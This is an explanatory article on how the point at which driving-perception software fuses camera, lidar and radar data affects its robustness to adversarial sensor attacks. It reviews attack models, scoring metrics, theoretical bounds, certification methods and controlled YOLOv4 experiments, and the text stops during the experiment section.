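# How early, deep and late sensor fusion differ in their vulnerability to adversarial attack

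## Where sensor data are combined and what an attacker can change

In automated driving, sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of which objects surround the vehicle, where they are and how they move. Waymo's self-driving cars have 29 cameras, 6 radars and 5 lidars, according to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Software can combine these data at almost any point between the raw signal and the finished list of objects, and research groups have tried most of them.

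An adversarial attack on a sensor fusion system is a deliberate change to what a sensor receives or delivers, intended to make the software err. Using several sensors is often said to offer protection because an attacker who fools the camera must still fool the lidar. How much protection it offers may depend on where the data are combined. Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and compares their results, so an error in one detector leaves the other's output intact. Early fusion combines the data in a single network. The network then has more data to offset the corrupted input, but the corrupted values also enter everything it computes afterwards. There are therefore plausible arguments for either design being more robust.

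### Camera, lidar and radar

A camera records colour on a dense grid. A car 20 metres ahead covers thousands of pixels, enough to show its brake lights and number plate. The camera does not measure distance, so a small car nearby and a larger one farther away could produce much the same pixels. Image quality also depends on light and weather.

Lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and times each return to locate a point in three dimensions. It measures positions accurately but produces few points. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a pedestrian and a pole 25 metres away that look almost identical as lidar points but are easy to tell apart in the photograph. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with a typical 32-beam scanner, fewer than 5% of the features a network extracts from the camera image line up with a lidar point.

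Automotive radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed. It measures speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by an object's motion. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking*, rate radar excellent on range, velocity and weather but poor on angular resolution and on distinguishing kinds of objects. Their ratings for cameras are nearly the reverse. Radar returns are also sparse and include clutter, meaning echoes that don't correspond to a real obstacle.

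Camera and lidar are only partly redundant. Both measure the direction of the car ahead quite well, but only the lidar measures its distance, so the camera data are of little help in detecting a lidar return that lies in the right direction at the wrong range.

### One car through each design

Suppose a car is driving 20 metres ahead in the same lane, in full view of the camera and lidar. Engineers have calibrated the two sensors, so the software can work out which pixel corresponds to each lidar point. Early, deep and late fusion all rely on this geometry in some form, but they use it differently.

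Early fusion joins the data at or near the input. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built a clear example from YOLOv4, a standard detector that draws two-dimensional boxes on images. They projected the lidar points onto the photograph and filled the gaps with the nearest value to make a full depth map. A second map records how far each filled-in value lies from an actual lidar return. These two maps and the red, green and blue channels form a five-channel image, which the detector processes much as it would a photograph. The detector has no separate branches for camera and lidar data, so its first layer already computes weighted sums of colour and distance.

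Point decoration adds information from the camera to lidar points before a lidar detector processes them. In PointPainting, a segmentation network first gives every pixel of the camera image a score for each class of object. On KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, the classes are car, pedestrian, cyclist and background. The software then projects each lidar point into the image and appends the scores from the pixel where it lands. A point on a car's bumper therefore goes from four numbers (three for position, one for reflectance) to eight, with a high value for "car" if the segmentation worked. A lidar detector, altered only to accept the longer input, then draws the box. Information passes only from camera to lidar, as a few class scores per point, and the detector receives no scores from pixels where no lidar point lands.

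In cascaded fusion, the camera image determines which lidar points the software processes. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that starts with a 2D detector, which draws a box around a car in the image and labels its class. Extending the box outward from the lens gives a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which contains every position the car could occupy. Only the lidar points inside the frustum go to the lidar networks, along with the class label. The first network separates the points on the car from those on the road, a building behind it or a cyclist partly in the way. It is designed for frustums that each contain exactly one object of interest. Further networks then fit a 3D box to the car's points.

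Feature-level fusion, also called deep fusion, gives each sensor its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into features, which are arrays of learned numbers that people mostly can't interpret. A learned network combines the features before the system has detected any objects. *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (Ku, Mozifian and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example called AVOD. AVOD redraws the lidar points as a top-down map with 10-centimetre cells, then runs one encoder on that map and an identical one on the photograph. It then tests about 80,000 to 100,000 candidate boxes per frame. For each box, it crops the corresponding patch from each encoder's feature map, resizes both patches to the same small grid and averages them element by element. A network scores the averaged patch and adjusts the box. The best candidates go through the same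 cropping and averaging again, at finer resolution, before AVOD reports any objects. AVOD therefore combines camera and lidar features twice, with equal weight each time.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *EPNet*, let the network learn the weight instead. For each lidar point on the car, EPNet samples the image features at the matching pixel and computes

w = σ(W tanh(U·F_P + V·F_I))

Here F_P is the point's lidar feature, F_I is the image feature, and U, V and W are learned matrices. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The network then joins F_P to w·F_I, so a weight near zero removes most of the camera's contribution at that point. EPNet repeats this step at several scales. Huang and colleagues designed the weight to suppress image features degraded by bad lighting or occlusion, not features manipulated by an attacker. Because F_I is an input to the formula, a manipulated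 image can influence its own weight.

Like point decoration, EPNet attaches image information to lidar points. PointPainting does this before the lidar detector starts, whereas EPNet does it repeatedly inside the network.

Bird's-eye-view (BEV) fusion is the form of feature-level fusion that places camera and lidar features on a shared top-down grid instead of attaching camera features to lidar points. In BEVFusion, the lidar features are easy to place because the points already have positions, so the network only has to flatten the features along the height axis. For the camera, the network must estimate depth. At each location in the image feature map, it predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres, then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the camera's line of sight, scaled by that distance's probability. Features from the car ahead therefore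 land in a row of cells that stretches away from the camera, and they are strongest around 20 metres if the depth estimate is good. Six cameras produce about two million of these points per frame. The software sums the points that fall in the same cell and stacks the camera grid on the lidar grid. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring cells, then smooths out small misalignments before the detection layers. The camera can add features to cells where the lidar returned nothing, which is impossible in PointPainting.

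Sensor data can also be combined close to the last layer. Wang and colleagues built a second YOLOv4 variant with one complete feature extractor for the photograph and another for the lidar maps. They concatenated the two sets of features and passed them to a single output layer that draws the boxes. This arrangement is called late feature fusion below. Each branch finishes extracting features of the car ahead before the two sets are combined, but only the shared output layer identifies it as a car.

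Decision-level fusion gives each sensor a complete detector. The usual example is Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as running perception separately for each sensor and fusing the outputs afterwards, for instance in tracking. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the lidar branch uses a map to discard points that lie off the road, then segments the rest into obstacles. Apollo's developer guide, *How to add a new fusion system*, specifies a fusion step that takes a frame of objects from a sensor and returns a list of fused objects. If the lidar branch reports an obstacle 20 metres ahead and the camera branch reports a car, the fusion step has to determine whether they are the same object, a process called association. *SoK* (Khan,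 Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 attack studies, gives a typical rule in which the system projects the lidar box into the image and pairs it with the camera box if the two overlap by more than a set fraction. If only one branch reports the car, the system's response depends on the rule or tracker that combines the outputs.

### The same names for different designs

Few of these terms are standard, and "late fusion" is used the least consistently. Wang and colleagues use it for late feature fusion, as do Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. The one "late" model in that paper, a depth estimator named DORN, concatenates radar and camera features after separate encoders. It has no second estimator whose output could still be correct if the first failed. The paper's introduction, however, equates "late" with "decision-level"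 and "early" with "feature-level", while a later passage defines early fusion as joining raw inputs or low-level features.

Khan and colleagues describe early fusion as combining data before feature extraction, but their formula for it concatenates the outputs of two feature extractors.

Hallyburton and colleagues sort designs into cascaded semantic, feature-level and integrated semantic fusion, and avoid the terms "early" and "late". In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues use "late" for fusing final object proposals and "deep" for fusing intermediate features, but concede that some algorithms fit several categories. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub calls the division into early, middle and late fusion ambiguous for neural-network detection in general. Intel's documentation for roadside equipment, *Sensor Fusion for Traffic Management*, uses different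 labels, contrasting "Post-Fusion" with "Intermediate-Fusion".

| Source | Its label | Example | Design as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Early fusion | Five-channel YOLOv4 | Early fusion |
| Wang and colleagues | Late fusion | Two-branch YOLOv4 | Late feature fusion |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mid-level fusion | CRN, RADIANT | Feature-level fusion (CRN: BEV fusion) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Late fusion | DORN with radar | Late feature fusion |
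| Hallyburton and colleagues | Cascaded semantic fusion | Frustum PointNet | Cascaded fusion |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Feature-level fusion | AVOD, EPNet | Feature-level fusion |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Integrated semantic fusion | Apollo | Decision-level fusion |
| Finkenzeller and colleagues | Early fusion | VirConv-L | Early fusion |
| Finkenzeller and colleagues | Deep fusion | EPNet | Feature-level fusion |
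| Finkenzeller and colleagues | Late fusion | CLOCs | Decision-level fusion |
| Finkenzeller and colleagues | Multi-stage fusion | Frustum ConvNet | Cascaded fusion |
| Khan and colleagues | Early (data-level) fusion | Formula joining extracted features | Feature-level fusion |
| Khan and colleagues | Late (decision-level) fusion | Matching of finished boxes | Decision-level fusion |
| Vora and colleagues | Sequential fusion | PointPainting | Point decoration |
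| Vora and colleagues | Detection seeding | Frustum PointNet | Cascaded fusion |
| Vora and colleagues | Object-centric fusion | AVOD | Feature-level fusion |
| Liu and colleagues | Point-level fusion, input decoration | PointPainting | Point decoration |
| Intel | Intermediate-Fusion | BEVFusion | BEV fusion |
| Intel | Post-Fusion | Camera and radar tracks | Decision-level fusion |

A finding about "late fusion" in one of these works may therefore not apply to the independent detectors that another work calls "late fusion".

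### What an attacker can change

An attacker may want to hide the car ahead (a false negative), make a car appear on an empty road (a false positive), or make the car ahead appear somewhere else (a translation). Hiding a car can lead to a collision, and creating one can force an emergency stop. Hallyburton and colleagues added translation because some cascaded designs allow only one 3D box for each camera box. If the attacker gets a false position accepted for that camera box, the real car disappears from the output, and neither of the other two terms describes the result well. Some studies, such as that of Zhou and colleagues, instead measure how much detection deteriorates overall.

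Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they have the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to the input will do the most damage. Wang and colleagues write this as an optimisation. Let x_i be the data from sensor i, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output gets worse. The attacker looks for changes δ_i that maximise

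L(f(…, x_i + δ_i·m_i, …), y), subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε_i for each attacked sensor and δ_i = 0 for every other sensor

The attacker can change each value by at most ε_i, so the perturbation is bounded. The mask m_i restricts where the changes may fall. A single-sensor attack has a nonzero δ for only one sensor, while a joint attack has a nonzero δ for two or more.

The bounds on an attacker's changes are in different units for different sensors. Wang and colleagues measure image changes in steps of pixel intensity and lidar changes in metres, and in one part of their work they set the bounds at 2 steps and 0.3 metres. These units cannot be converted into each other, so a finding that a model withstands a lidar attack better than a camera attack partly reflects how large the experimenters made each attack.

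Black-box attackers don't know the model's parameters, but the term covers attacks that require very different levels of skill. Zhou and colleagues apply it to blurring the image or distorting it with an extra lens, changes that aren't tuned to a particular model. Hallyburton and colleagues' attacker also has no access to the software, but chooses where to place false lidar points by reasoning about how camera and lidar data correspond. An attack is adaptive when its designer has fitted it to the specific system under test, including how that system combines its sensors. Knowing the parameters is one way to do this, but an attacker who understands the fusion geometry well can partly adapt an attack without them.

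Attacks also differ in physical form. A bounded perturbation usually spreads over the whole image and may be invisible, which suits mathematical study but would be hard to produce on a road. A patch is more practical there because it is confined to a small area, such as a printed panel on a vehicle, but it is conspicuous. Wang and colleagues approximate a patch by setting the mask to allow changes only inside the boxes around cars, though they still bound the size of the changes. Spoofed points are false lidar returns that an attacker produces with their own light source. Hallyburton and colleagues assume that the attacker can add at most 200 of these points per frame and cannot tamper with the camera. The limit of 200 comes from earlier work, which had raised it from 60.

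An attacker can target the camera and lidar together with a single physical object placed on the road. An attacker inside the vehicle's network can delay measurements without changing them, so that the fusion software pairs a current camera image with an old lidar scan. Finkenzeller and colleagues study this delay attack.

### How the studies keep score

Evaluating a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. A common measure is intersection over union, the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Finkenzeller and colleagues count a box as correct if this value exceeds 0.5. Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use the nuScenes benchmark, which instead uses the distance between the centres of the boxes. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the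 detector found.

Average precision combines precision and recall. Suppose a scene has four real cars and a detector outputs four boxes, which are right, right, wrong and right when ranked from most to least confident. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second, and 3/4 at the third, because one of the four boxes so far is wrong. The detector never finds the fourth car, which counts as 0. The average over the four cars is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these averages over all object classes. If the only classes are cars at 0.69 and pedestrians at 0.51, mAP is 0.60. Some papers multiply mAP by 100, so BEVFusion's 70.2 on the nuScenes test set is equivalent to 0.702, while Wang and colleagues' early-fusion model scores 0.361 on a different task and dataset.

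mAP makes up half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS). The other half is the average of five measures of how accurately the detector describes the position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked or moving) of the objects it finds. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. If they average 0.70 in the example, NDS is half of 0.60 plus half of 0.70, or 0.65.

If an attacker hides the car that the detector found with the highest confidence, the remaining boxes are right, wrong and right, in that order. Average precision for cars drops to (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.42, and mAP drops to 0.46. If the attacker tries the same attack in 50 scenes and hides the car in 20 of them, the attack success rate is 40%.

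Attack success rates and losses in detection scores such as mAP cannot be converted into one another. Hiding the car straight ahead counts as the same success for the attacker whether the scene contains four cars or forty, but with forty it would barely change mAP. An attack can also lower mAP substantially by erasing distant parked cars while the detector still finds the car in the lane ahead. Hallyburton and colleagues report success rates, whereas Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report losses in detection scores, so their results describe different kinds of damage even where the fusion designs match.

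## What the structure of each design predicts

The structure of a fusion system already determines which parts of its output an altered sensor can affect. Decision-level fusion has the form

R(D_c(I), D_l(P))

where I is the camera image, P is the lidar point cloud, and D_c and D_l are the camera and lidar detectors. Each detector returns a list of objects, usually boxes with a class and a confidence score. R is the rule or tracker that turns the two lists into one. Feature-level fusion has the form

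h(E_c(I), E_l(P))

where E_c and E_l are the camera and lidar encoders, and h is the learned network that combines their features and draws the boxes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, write their networks this way for any number of sensors. The two-branch YOLOv4 that Wang and colleagues call late fusion also has this form, because its shared output layer is part of h. Early fusion has no separate encoders, only a single network f(I, P).

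If an attacker replaces the image I with an altered image I′ and leaves the lidar alone, D_l(P) does not change in decision-level fusion. The altered image can only change the list that D_c passes to R. The worst possible damage is therefore the worst R can do when given the correct lidar list and an arbitrary camera list.

In feature-level fusion, E_l(P) also stays intact, but h computes its output from both sets of features, and the formula doesn't limit how far E_c(I′) can shift the result. The attack may still fail. Decision-level fusion is a special case of the second formula, in which the encoders are complete detectors and h is R, so a learned h could in principle behave like a cautious rule. But ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered data and doesn't specifically favor such caution.

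### The combining rule determines which attack fails

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on R. Suppose the lidar detector misses 5% of objects and the camera detector misses 10%, and their errors are independent, so the camera also misses 10% of the objects that the lidar misses.

If R requires both detectors to agree, it reports an object with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and misses 14.5%. If R accepts a report from either detector, it misses only the objects that both miss, which is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If an attacker blinds the camera to one object, the "both" rule always misses that object, while the "either" rule misses it only when the lidar does too, which happens 5% of the time.

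For created objects the advantage reverses, and "both" is the safer rule. If each detector has a 2% chance of a false alarm at a given empty spot, an attacker who makes the camera detector report a car there always succeeds under "either" but succeeds only 2% of the time under "both", because the lidar detector must also raise a false alarm at that spot.

Adding a radar detector that misses 20% of objects makes a two-of-three vote possible. The vote misses an object when at least two detectors miss it:

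(0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80) + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.20) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.033

That is 3.3%. With the camera blinded, both of the others must see the object, so the vote misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. If the radar also has a 2% false-alarm rate, the results are:

| Rule | Real object missed, no attack | Real object missed, camera blinded | False object, no attack | False object, camera deceived |
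|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camera and lidar | 14.5% | 100% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Either camera or lidar | 0.5% | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| Two of camera, lidar and radar | 3.3% | 24% | 0.12% | 4% |

All three rows describe decision-level fusion with the same camera and lidar detectors, so the label "late fusion" doesn't determine how secure a design is. An engineer who worries mainly about phantom braking would choose a different R from one who worries about hitting an unseen car, and each choice leaves the system vulnerable to attacks that cause the other failure.

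With only two detectors, a cleverer rule can't avoid this trade-off. When the camera reports a car and the lidar doesn't, an attacker may have added the car to the image or hidden it from the lidar. R receives the same two lists in both cases, so it has to give the same output. If it reports the car, attackers can create cars through the camera, and if it drops the car, they can hide real cars from the lidar. To tell the cases apart, R needs more information, such as a record of where the car was a moment ago or data from a third sensor.

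How much a third sensor helps depends on its accuracy. Once the camera is blind, the two-of-three vote requires both lidar and radar to detect an object, and the radar's poor detection rate accounts for most of the 24% miss rate. The lidar alone would miss only 5% in this example. But the vote offers some protection against both hiding and creation, whichever single sensor the attacker reaches.

Assuming independent errors makes the "either" rule look better than it is, because distance and occlusion make objects hard for every sensor to detect. If the camera also misses half the objects that the lidar misses, the rule misses 2.5% in normal use instead of 0.5%. With the camera blinded, it still misses 5% on average, but an attacker can choose targets that the lidar is more likely to miss. If the lidar misses 30% of distant pedestrians, an attacker who blinds the camera to a distant pedestrian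 succeeds 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that agreement is known, but R has to infer it from two boxes. Khan and colleagues argue that this matching logic becomes a new dependency that attackers can target directly. The usual test, overlap in the image, doesn't check distance along the camera's line of sight, which attackers can exploit with spoofed lidar points. Complete driving software may replace any of these three rules with tracking and sensor-specific exceptions.

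### A learned rule on finished detections

R can be a neural network. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) combines a camera detector and a lidar detector without retraining either. For every pair of overlapping boxes, its network receives four numbers: the overlap in the image, the two confidence scores and the distance from the lidar to the 3D box. The network gives each pair a new score, and each lidar box keeps the highest score among its pairs. When a lidar box has no camera match, the network receives −1 in place of the overlap and the camera score, so it can learn how to score boxes that only the lidar detected. Whether a car with no camera match is kept therefore depends on the trained weights, rather than on a fixed "both" or "either" rule.

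The structure of CLOCs still limits what a camera attack can do, because CLOCs only rescores boxes that the lidar detector has proposed. An altered image therefore can't add or move a 3D box. Pang and colleagues write that late fusion "prunes rather than creates new detections".

This limit still leaves an attacker many boxes to exploit. Pruning works best when the detectors propose far too many boxes, so Pang and colleagues set the confidence thresholds as low as possible and skip the usual step of removing duplicates. SECOND, one of the lidar detectors they use, proposes 70,400 boxes per frame, nearly all of them wrong. An attacker working through the camera only needs to raise the score of one of these wrong boxes. The 2% false-alarm rate in the example above applies to a detector's final output, and the rate for raw candidates like these would be far higher.

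Restricting the input to R also reduces accuracy. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes box-level fusion as efficient but limited in potential, because the rule never receives the detailed features inside each network. Deep fusion is attractive largely because it uses those features, but the same access lets a corrupted image influence everything downstream.

### What sets the damage in feature fusion

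A linear score shows what determines the size of that influence. Let x_c and x_l be the camera and lidar features for one place on the road, and suppose the system reports a car there when

s = w_c·x_c + w_l·x_l

is greater than 1. The vectors w_c and w_l contain one learned weight per feature. An attacker who can change each camera feature by at most ε does the most harm by moving every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers s by ε‖w_c‖₁, where ‖w_c‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. The same attack on the lidar features lowers s by ε‖w_l‖₁.

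Suppose a car ahead adds 1 to the score through each sensor, so s = 2, and the absolute weights add up to 2 for the camera and 0.5 for the lidar. With ε = 1.5, the camera attack lowers s by 3, to −1, and the system misses the car. The lidar attack lowers s by only 0.75, to 1.25, and the system still reports the car. Swapping the weights would make the lidar attack the one that succeeds. The two sensors contribute equally on unaltered data in this example, so nothing in normal operation would reveal that the system is much easier to attack through the camera.

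This model can also be compared with decision-level fusion by splitting its score into camera and lidar parts and treating each as a separate detector that reports a car when its own part exceeds 0.5. On an empty road with no attack, both parts are 0. A small camera attack (ε = 0.3) can shift the camera part by 0.6, and a large one (ε = 1.5) can shift it by 3.

| Camera attack | Summed score | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
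|---|---|---|---|
| Small, to hide a car | Car reported | Car missed | Car reported |
| Small, to create a car | No false car | No false car | False car |
| Large, to hide a car | Car missed | Car missed | Car reported |
| Large, to create a car | False car | No false car | False car |

The summed score withstands small attacks in either direction because the intact lidar evidence offsets them, but it fails against large ones. Each decision-level rule withstands attacks of any size in one direction but fails against even small attacks in the other. Experiments could therefore correctly find that feature-level fusion is more robust to faint perturbations and that a suitable decision-level rule is more robust to strong ones.

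Early fusion and feature-level fusion are equivalent when every part of the network is linear. Two linear encoders followed by a linear h reduce to one weight per input value, as does a linear early-fusion network. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of real networks or from how training shapes them, so only experiments can show whether one design is more robust.

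Zhou and colleagues explain their camera–radar results similarly. They attribute the severe damage from altered images to designs that depend mainly on the camera, and the lesser damage from altered radar data to steps that filter radar points, match them to objects or reduce their weight.

### Kim and Ghosh on single-source robustness

A network can come to depend too much on one sensor without losing any accuracy on clean data. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, prove this for a linear model. They divide the available information into z₁, which only source 1 provides, z₂, which only source 2 provides, and z₃, which both provide. For a camera and a lidar, these might be colour, depth, and general evidence that an object is present. The correct answer is

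y = β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂ + β₃·z₃

where the β's are fixed weights. The fusion model receives z₃ twice, once from each source, and computes

f = (β₁·z₁ + g₁·z₃) + (β₂·z₂ + g₂·z₃), with g₁ + g₂ = β₃

Every way of dividing β₃ between g₁ and g₂ gives a perfect answer on clean data, but the divisions differ in their error when one source is disturbed. Adding independent random noise with variance σ² to every value from source 1 gives an expected squared error of σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The same noise on source 2 gives σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

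In a scalar example with β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 4, an even split of g₁ = g₂ = 2 gives an error of 5σ² whichever source is noisy. If the model instead takes all the shared information from source 2, noise on source 1 gives an error of only σ², but noise on source 2 gives an error of 17σ². Both models would score the same in a test on clean data.

The theorem gives the division that minimises the worse of the two errors. When neither source's own information dominates, the best choice makes the errors equal:

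g₁ = ½(1 + (‖β₂‖² − ‖β₁‖²)/‖β₃‖²)·β₃

If β₂ rises to 2 in the example, the best split is g₁ = 2.375 and g₂ = 1.625, and noise on either source increases the loss by 6.64σ². With an even split, the increase would be 8σ² in the worse case. The model should therefore take more of the shared information from the source it relies on less for other information.

If ‖β₂‖² is at least ‖β₁‖² + ‖β₃‖², the best model takes all the shared information from source 1, but noise on source 2 still adds σ²‖β₂‖² to the loss. No other division of the shared information can lower that figure, because only source 2 provides z₂. A lidar's distance measurements are a likely example of information that only one sensor provides.

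Training with noise on all sources at once, a common way to make models robust, always leads to the even split in this model, so it is suboptimal for single-source noise whenever β₁ and β₂ differ in size. Kim and Ghosh note that standard least-squares training also gives the even split. The theorem proves that a lopsided model can be accurate on clean data, but not that training will produce one.

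For deliberate attacks, Kim and Ghosh replace the regression with a logistic classifier and let the attacker change each value by at most ε. An attack on one source then lowers the score by ε(‖β₁‖₁ + ‖g₁‖₁) or ε(‖β₂‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁), depending on the source, which is the same kind of expression as in the example above. They conclude that training against attacks on both sources at once is enough when neither source's own information dominates. However, this joint training allows the safest division of β₃ between g₁ and g₂ without requiring it. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 4, a joint attack lowers the score by 6ε for every division from g₁ = 0 to g₁ = 4, but an attack on one source lowers it by 3ε if the split is even and by as much as 5ε if it is most uneven. Wang and colleagues also point out that the adversarial proof covers only logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep detector.

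Kim and Ghosh's experiments suggest that the imbalance arises in practice. They added random noise to one sensor at a time in AVOD, which averages camera and lidar features with equal weight. On easy cars in KITTI, AVOD's 3D average precision was 76.4 out of 100 on clean data. Noise on one sensor lowered it to 47.4, while noise on the other lowered it to about 74. AVOD evidently depended more on one sensor despite the equal weights, although noise levels in pixels and in lidar coordinates aren't strictly comparable.

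Training on whichever single-sensor noise did more damage raised the lower score to 71.7, with almost no loss of performance on clean data. Replacing the plain average with a fusion layer that learned which features to mix raised the lower score to 62.0 without special training. Two systems that fuse at the same point can therefore differ greatly in robustness. The noise was random, however, and an attacker who calculates the worst change could do more harm at the same magnitude.

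Yang and colleagues tested calculated attacks, including attacks on a 2D detector for KITTI that combines a camera image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map from stereo cameras. They found that an attack on one input could outweigh the two intact ones. Redundancy in the data didn't protect the detector, because h had not learned to use it for protection.

Their remedy adds something like a vote to h. An extra network estimates which input, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The system computes fused results leaving out each input in turn, plus one using all of them, then weights these results by the network's estimates. Yang and colleagues report large gains, even against attackers who know about the defence. The extra network still takes the altered features as input, so the protection comes from training and isn't guaranteed. The method suits three inputs better than two, since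 when only two inputs disagree, the system can't tell from the mismatch which one is wrong.

### Designs in which the camera guides the lidar detector

Point decoration falls between these forms in structure. An altered image can change the class scores attached to existing lidar points, but it can't add a point, move one or change its reflectance.

In this design, a camera attack should be able to hide a car by relabelling the lidar points on it as background, or create a false object by relabelling points on a wall or a pole as a car or a pedestrian. It should be much less able to place a car in mid-road, where the only lidar points lie flat on the ground, unless the detector relies so heavily on the camera's labels that it ignores the shape of the points. False or misplaced objects should also stay close to real lidar points.

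Class scores also limit the attack if they are probabilities, because they then lie between 0 and 1 and no attack can change any of them by more than 1. Features inside a deep network often have no such limit. In the linear model, the damage to a decorated detector stops growing once every score on the object is wrong. The maximum damage could still be enough to hide the object, because it depends on how heavily the detector weights those scores.

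BEV fusion isn't tied to lidar points in this way, so its structure allows an altered image to contribute evidence for an object in empty space. Whether the detection layers then output a detection depends on their training.

A cascade that starts from a camera box behaves like the "both" rule when the camera misses an object. The lidar networks never process that object's points, so an attacker who blinds the camera hides the object, however clearly it appears in the lidar data. The resemblance is weaker for created objects, because the lidar stage of Frustum PointNets is built on the assumption that every camera box contains an object. It can't be expected to reject a false box as an independent detector might.

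### Formal guarantees

Under an "either" rule, if R never discards or moves a lidar box because of the camera, no change to the image can hide an object that the lidar detector has found. This guarantee doesn't cover false objects or attacks on the lidar.

For learned fusion, a comparable guarantee needs a certificate, a proof that the output stays correct for every change within a stated limit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify two camera–lidar detectors: CLOCs, which is decision-level with a learned rule, and FocalsConv, which brings image features into a lidar network and is therefore feature-level. Their method adds random noise to both inputs, runs the detector 1,000 times and uses the median result. If the image changes by a total distance M_x and the point cloud by M_p, the new median confidence can't fall below the original results' percentile

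q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

Here σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels for the two sensors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the square root equals 1, q is 0.16, so the median after the change is at least as high as the 16th percentile before it.

The certification covers two kinds of movement by the car ahead, a rotation of up to 30 degrees or a shift to any distance between 10 and 15 metres. Both sensors observe the real movement. The method tests closely spaced positions and uses the formula to cover the gaps between them. This requires a further assumption about the gaps, which Huang, Li and colleagues checked empirically. In 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement, they certified the following shares. "Found" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "placed" means an intersection over union above 0.5.

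| Detector | Rotation: found | Rotation: placed | Shift: found | Shift: placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs (decision-level) | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv (feature-level) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MonoCon (camera only) | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND (lidar only) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs performs better overall, but FocalsConv is better at detecting a rotated car. When the researchers searched for the worst rotation within 15 degrees, none of its boxes passed, so its zeros for placement under rotation aren't due only to a weakness of the proof. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the fusion mechanism may be responsible. The two systems also differ in their detectors and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of where fusion happens.

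None of these figures covers a camera patch or spoofed lidar points. The formula would cover a change to the camera image alone, but only a tiny one. The rotation tests used noise of 0.25 and images of 64 by 87 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a camera change that brings q down to 0.16 amounts to about half an intensity step in every colour value.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies against an attacker who can alter a limited number of pixels in any way, in both sensors at once. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of pixels from each input, makes a prediction from every sample and takes a vote. If few pixels have changed, most samples contain none of them. The paper tests the method on emotion recognition and on a feature-level network that marks the drivable road from colour and depth images. It does not test object detection, although neither MMCert nor COMMIT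 depends on a particular network design.

It can cover only a small number of pixels. In the road test, each sample kept 9,000 of the 465,750 colour pixels and 1,000 of the 465,750 depth pixels. By the paper's formula, even a unanimous vote is certified only if at least half the possible samples avoid every altered pixel. That allows roughly 35 altered pixels in the colour image alone, or 320 in the depth image alone. A printed panel on the back of a car 20 metres ahead would easily exceed the limit.

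## Controlled experiments that move only the point of fusion

An experimenter can test whether the point of fusion itself affects robustness by building two networks from the same parts, training them on the same data and changing only where the sensor data are combined. For camera and lidar, Wang and colleagues came closest to this with their five-channel and two-branch YOLOv4 detectors. The two-branch model uses late feature fusion, so the experiment did not test independent detectors.

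### Camera and lidar in YOLOv4

Wang and colleagues trained both models from scratch on a tenth of the frames in Waymo's driving dataset, using only the front camera. Starting from weights learned on ordinary photographs could have biased the models towards the camera. Two further models, one for images alone and one for lidar depth maps alone, served as baselines. The test set has 202 frames, the first from each validation sequence, because frames within a sequence look much alike. A repeat on KITTI started from the Waymo-trained weights and used 118 test frames. On unaltered data the models had these mAP scores:

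| Model | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Late feature fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Image only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| Lidar only | 0.238 | 0.323 |

Using both sensors helped on both datasets. Early fusion scored 0.011 higher than late feature fusion, but on 202 frames that difference is too small to mean much.

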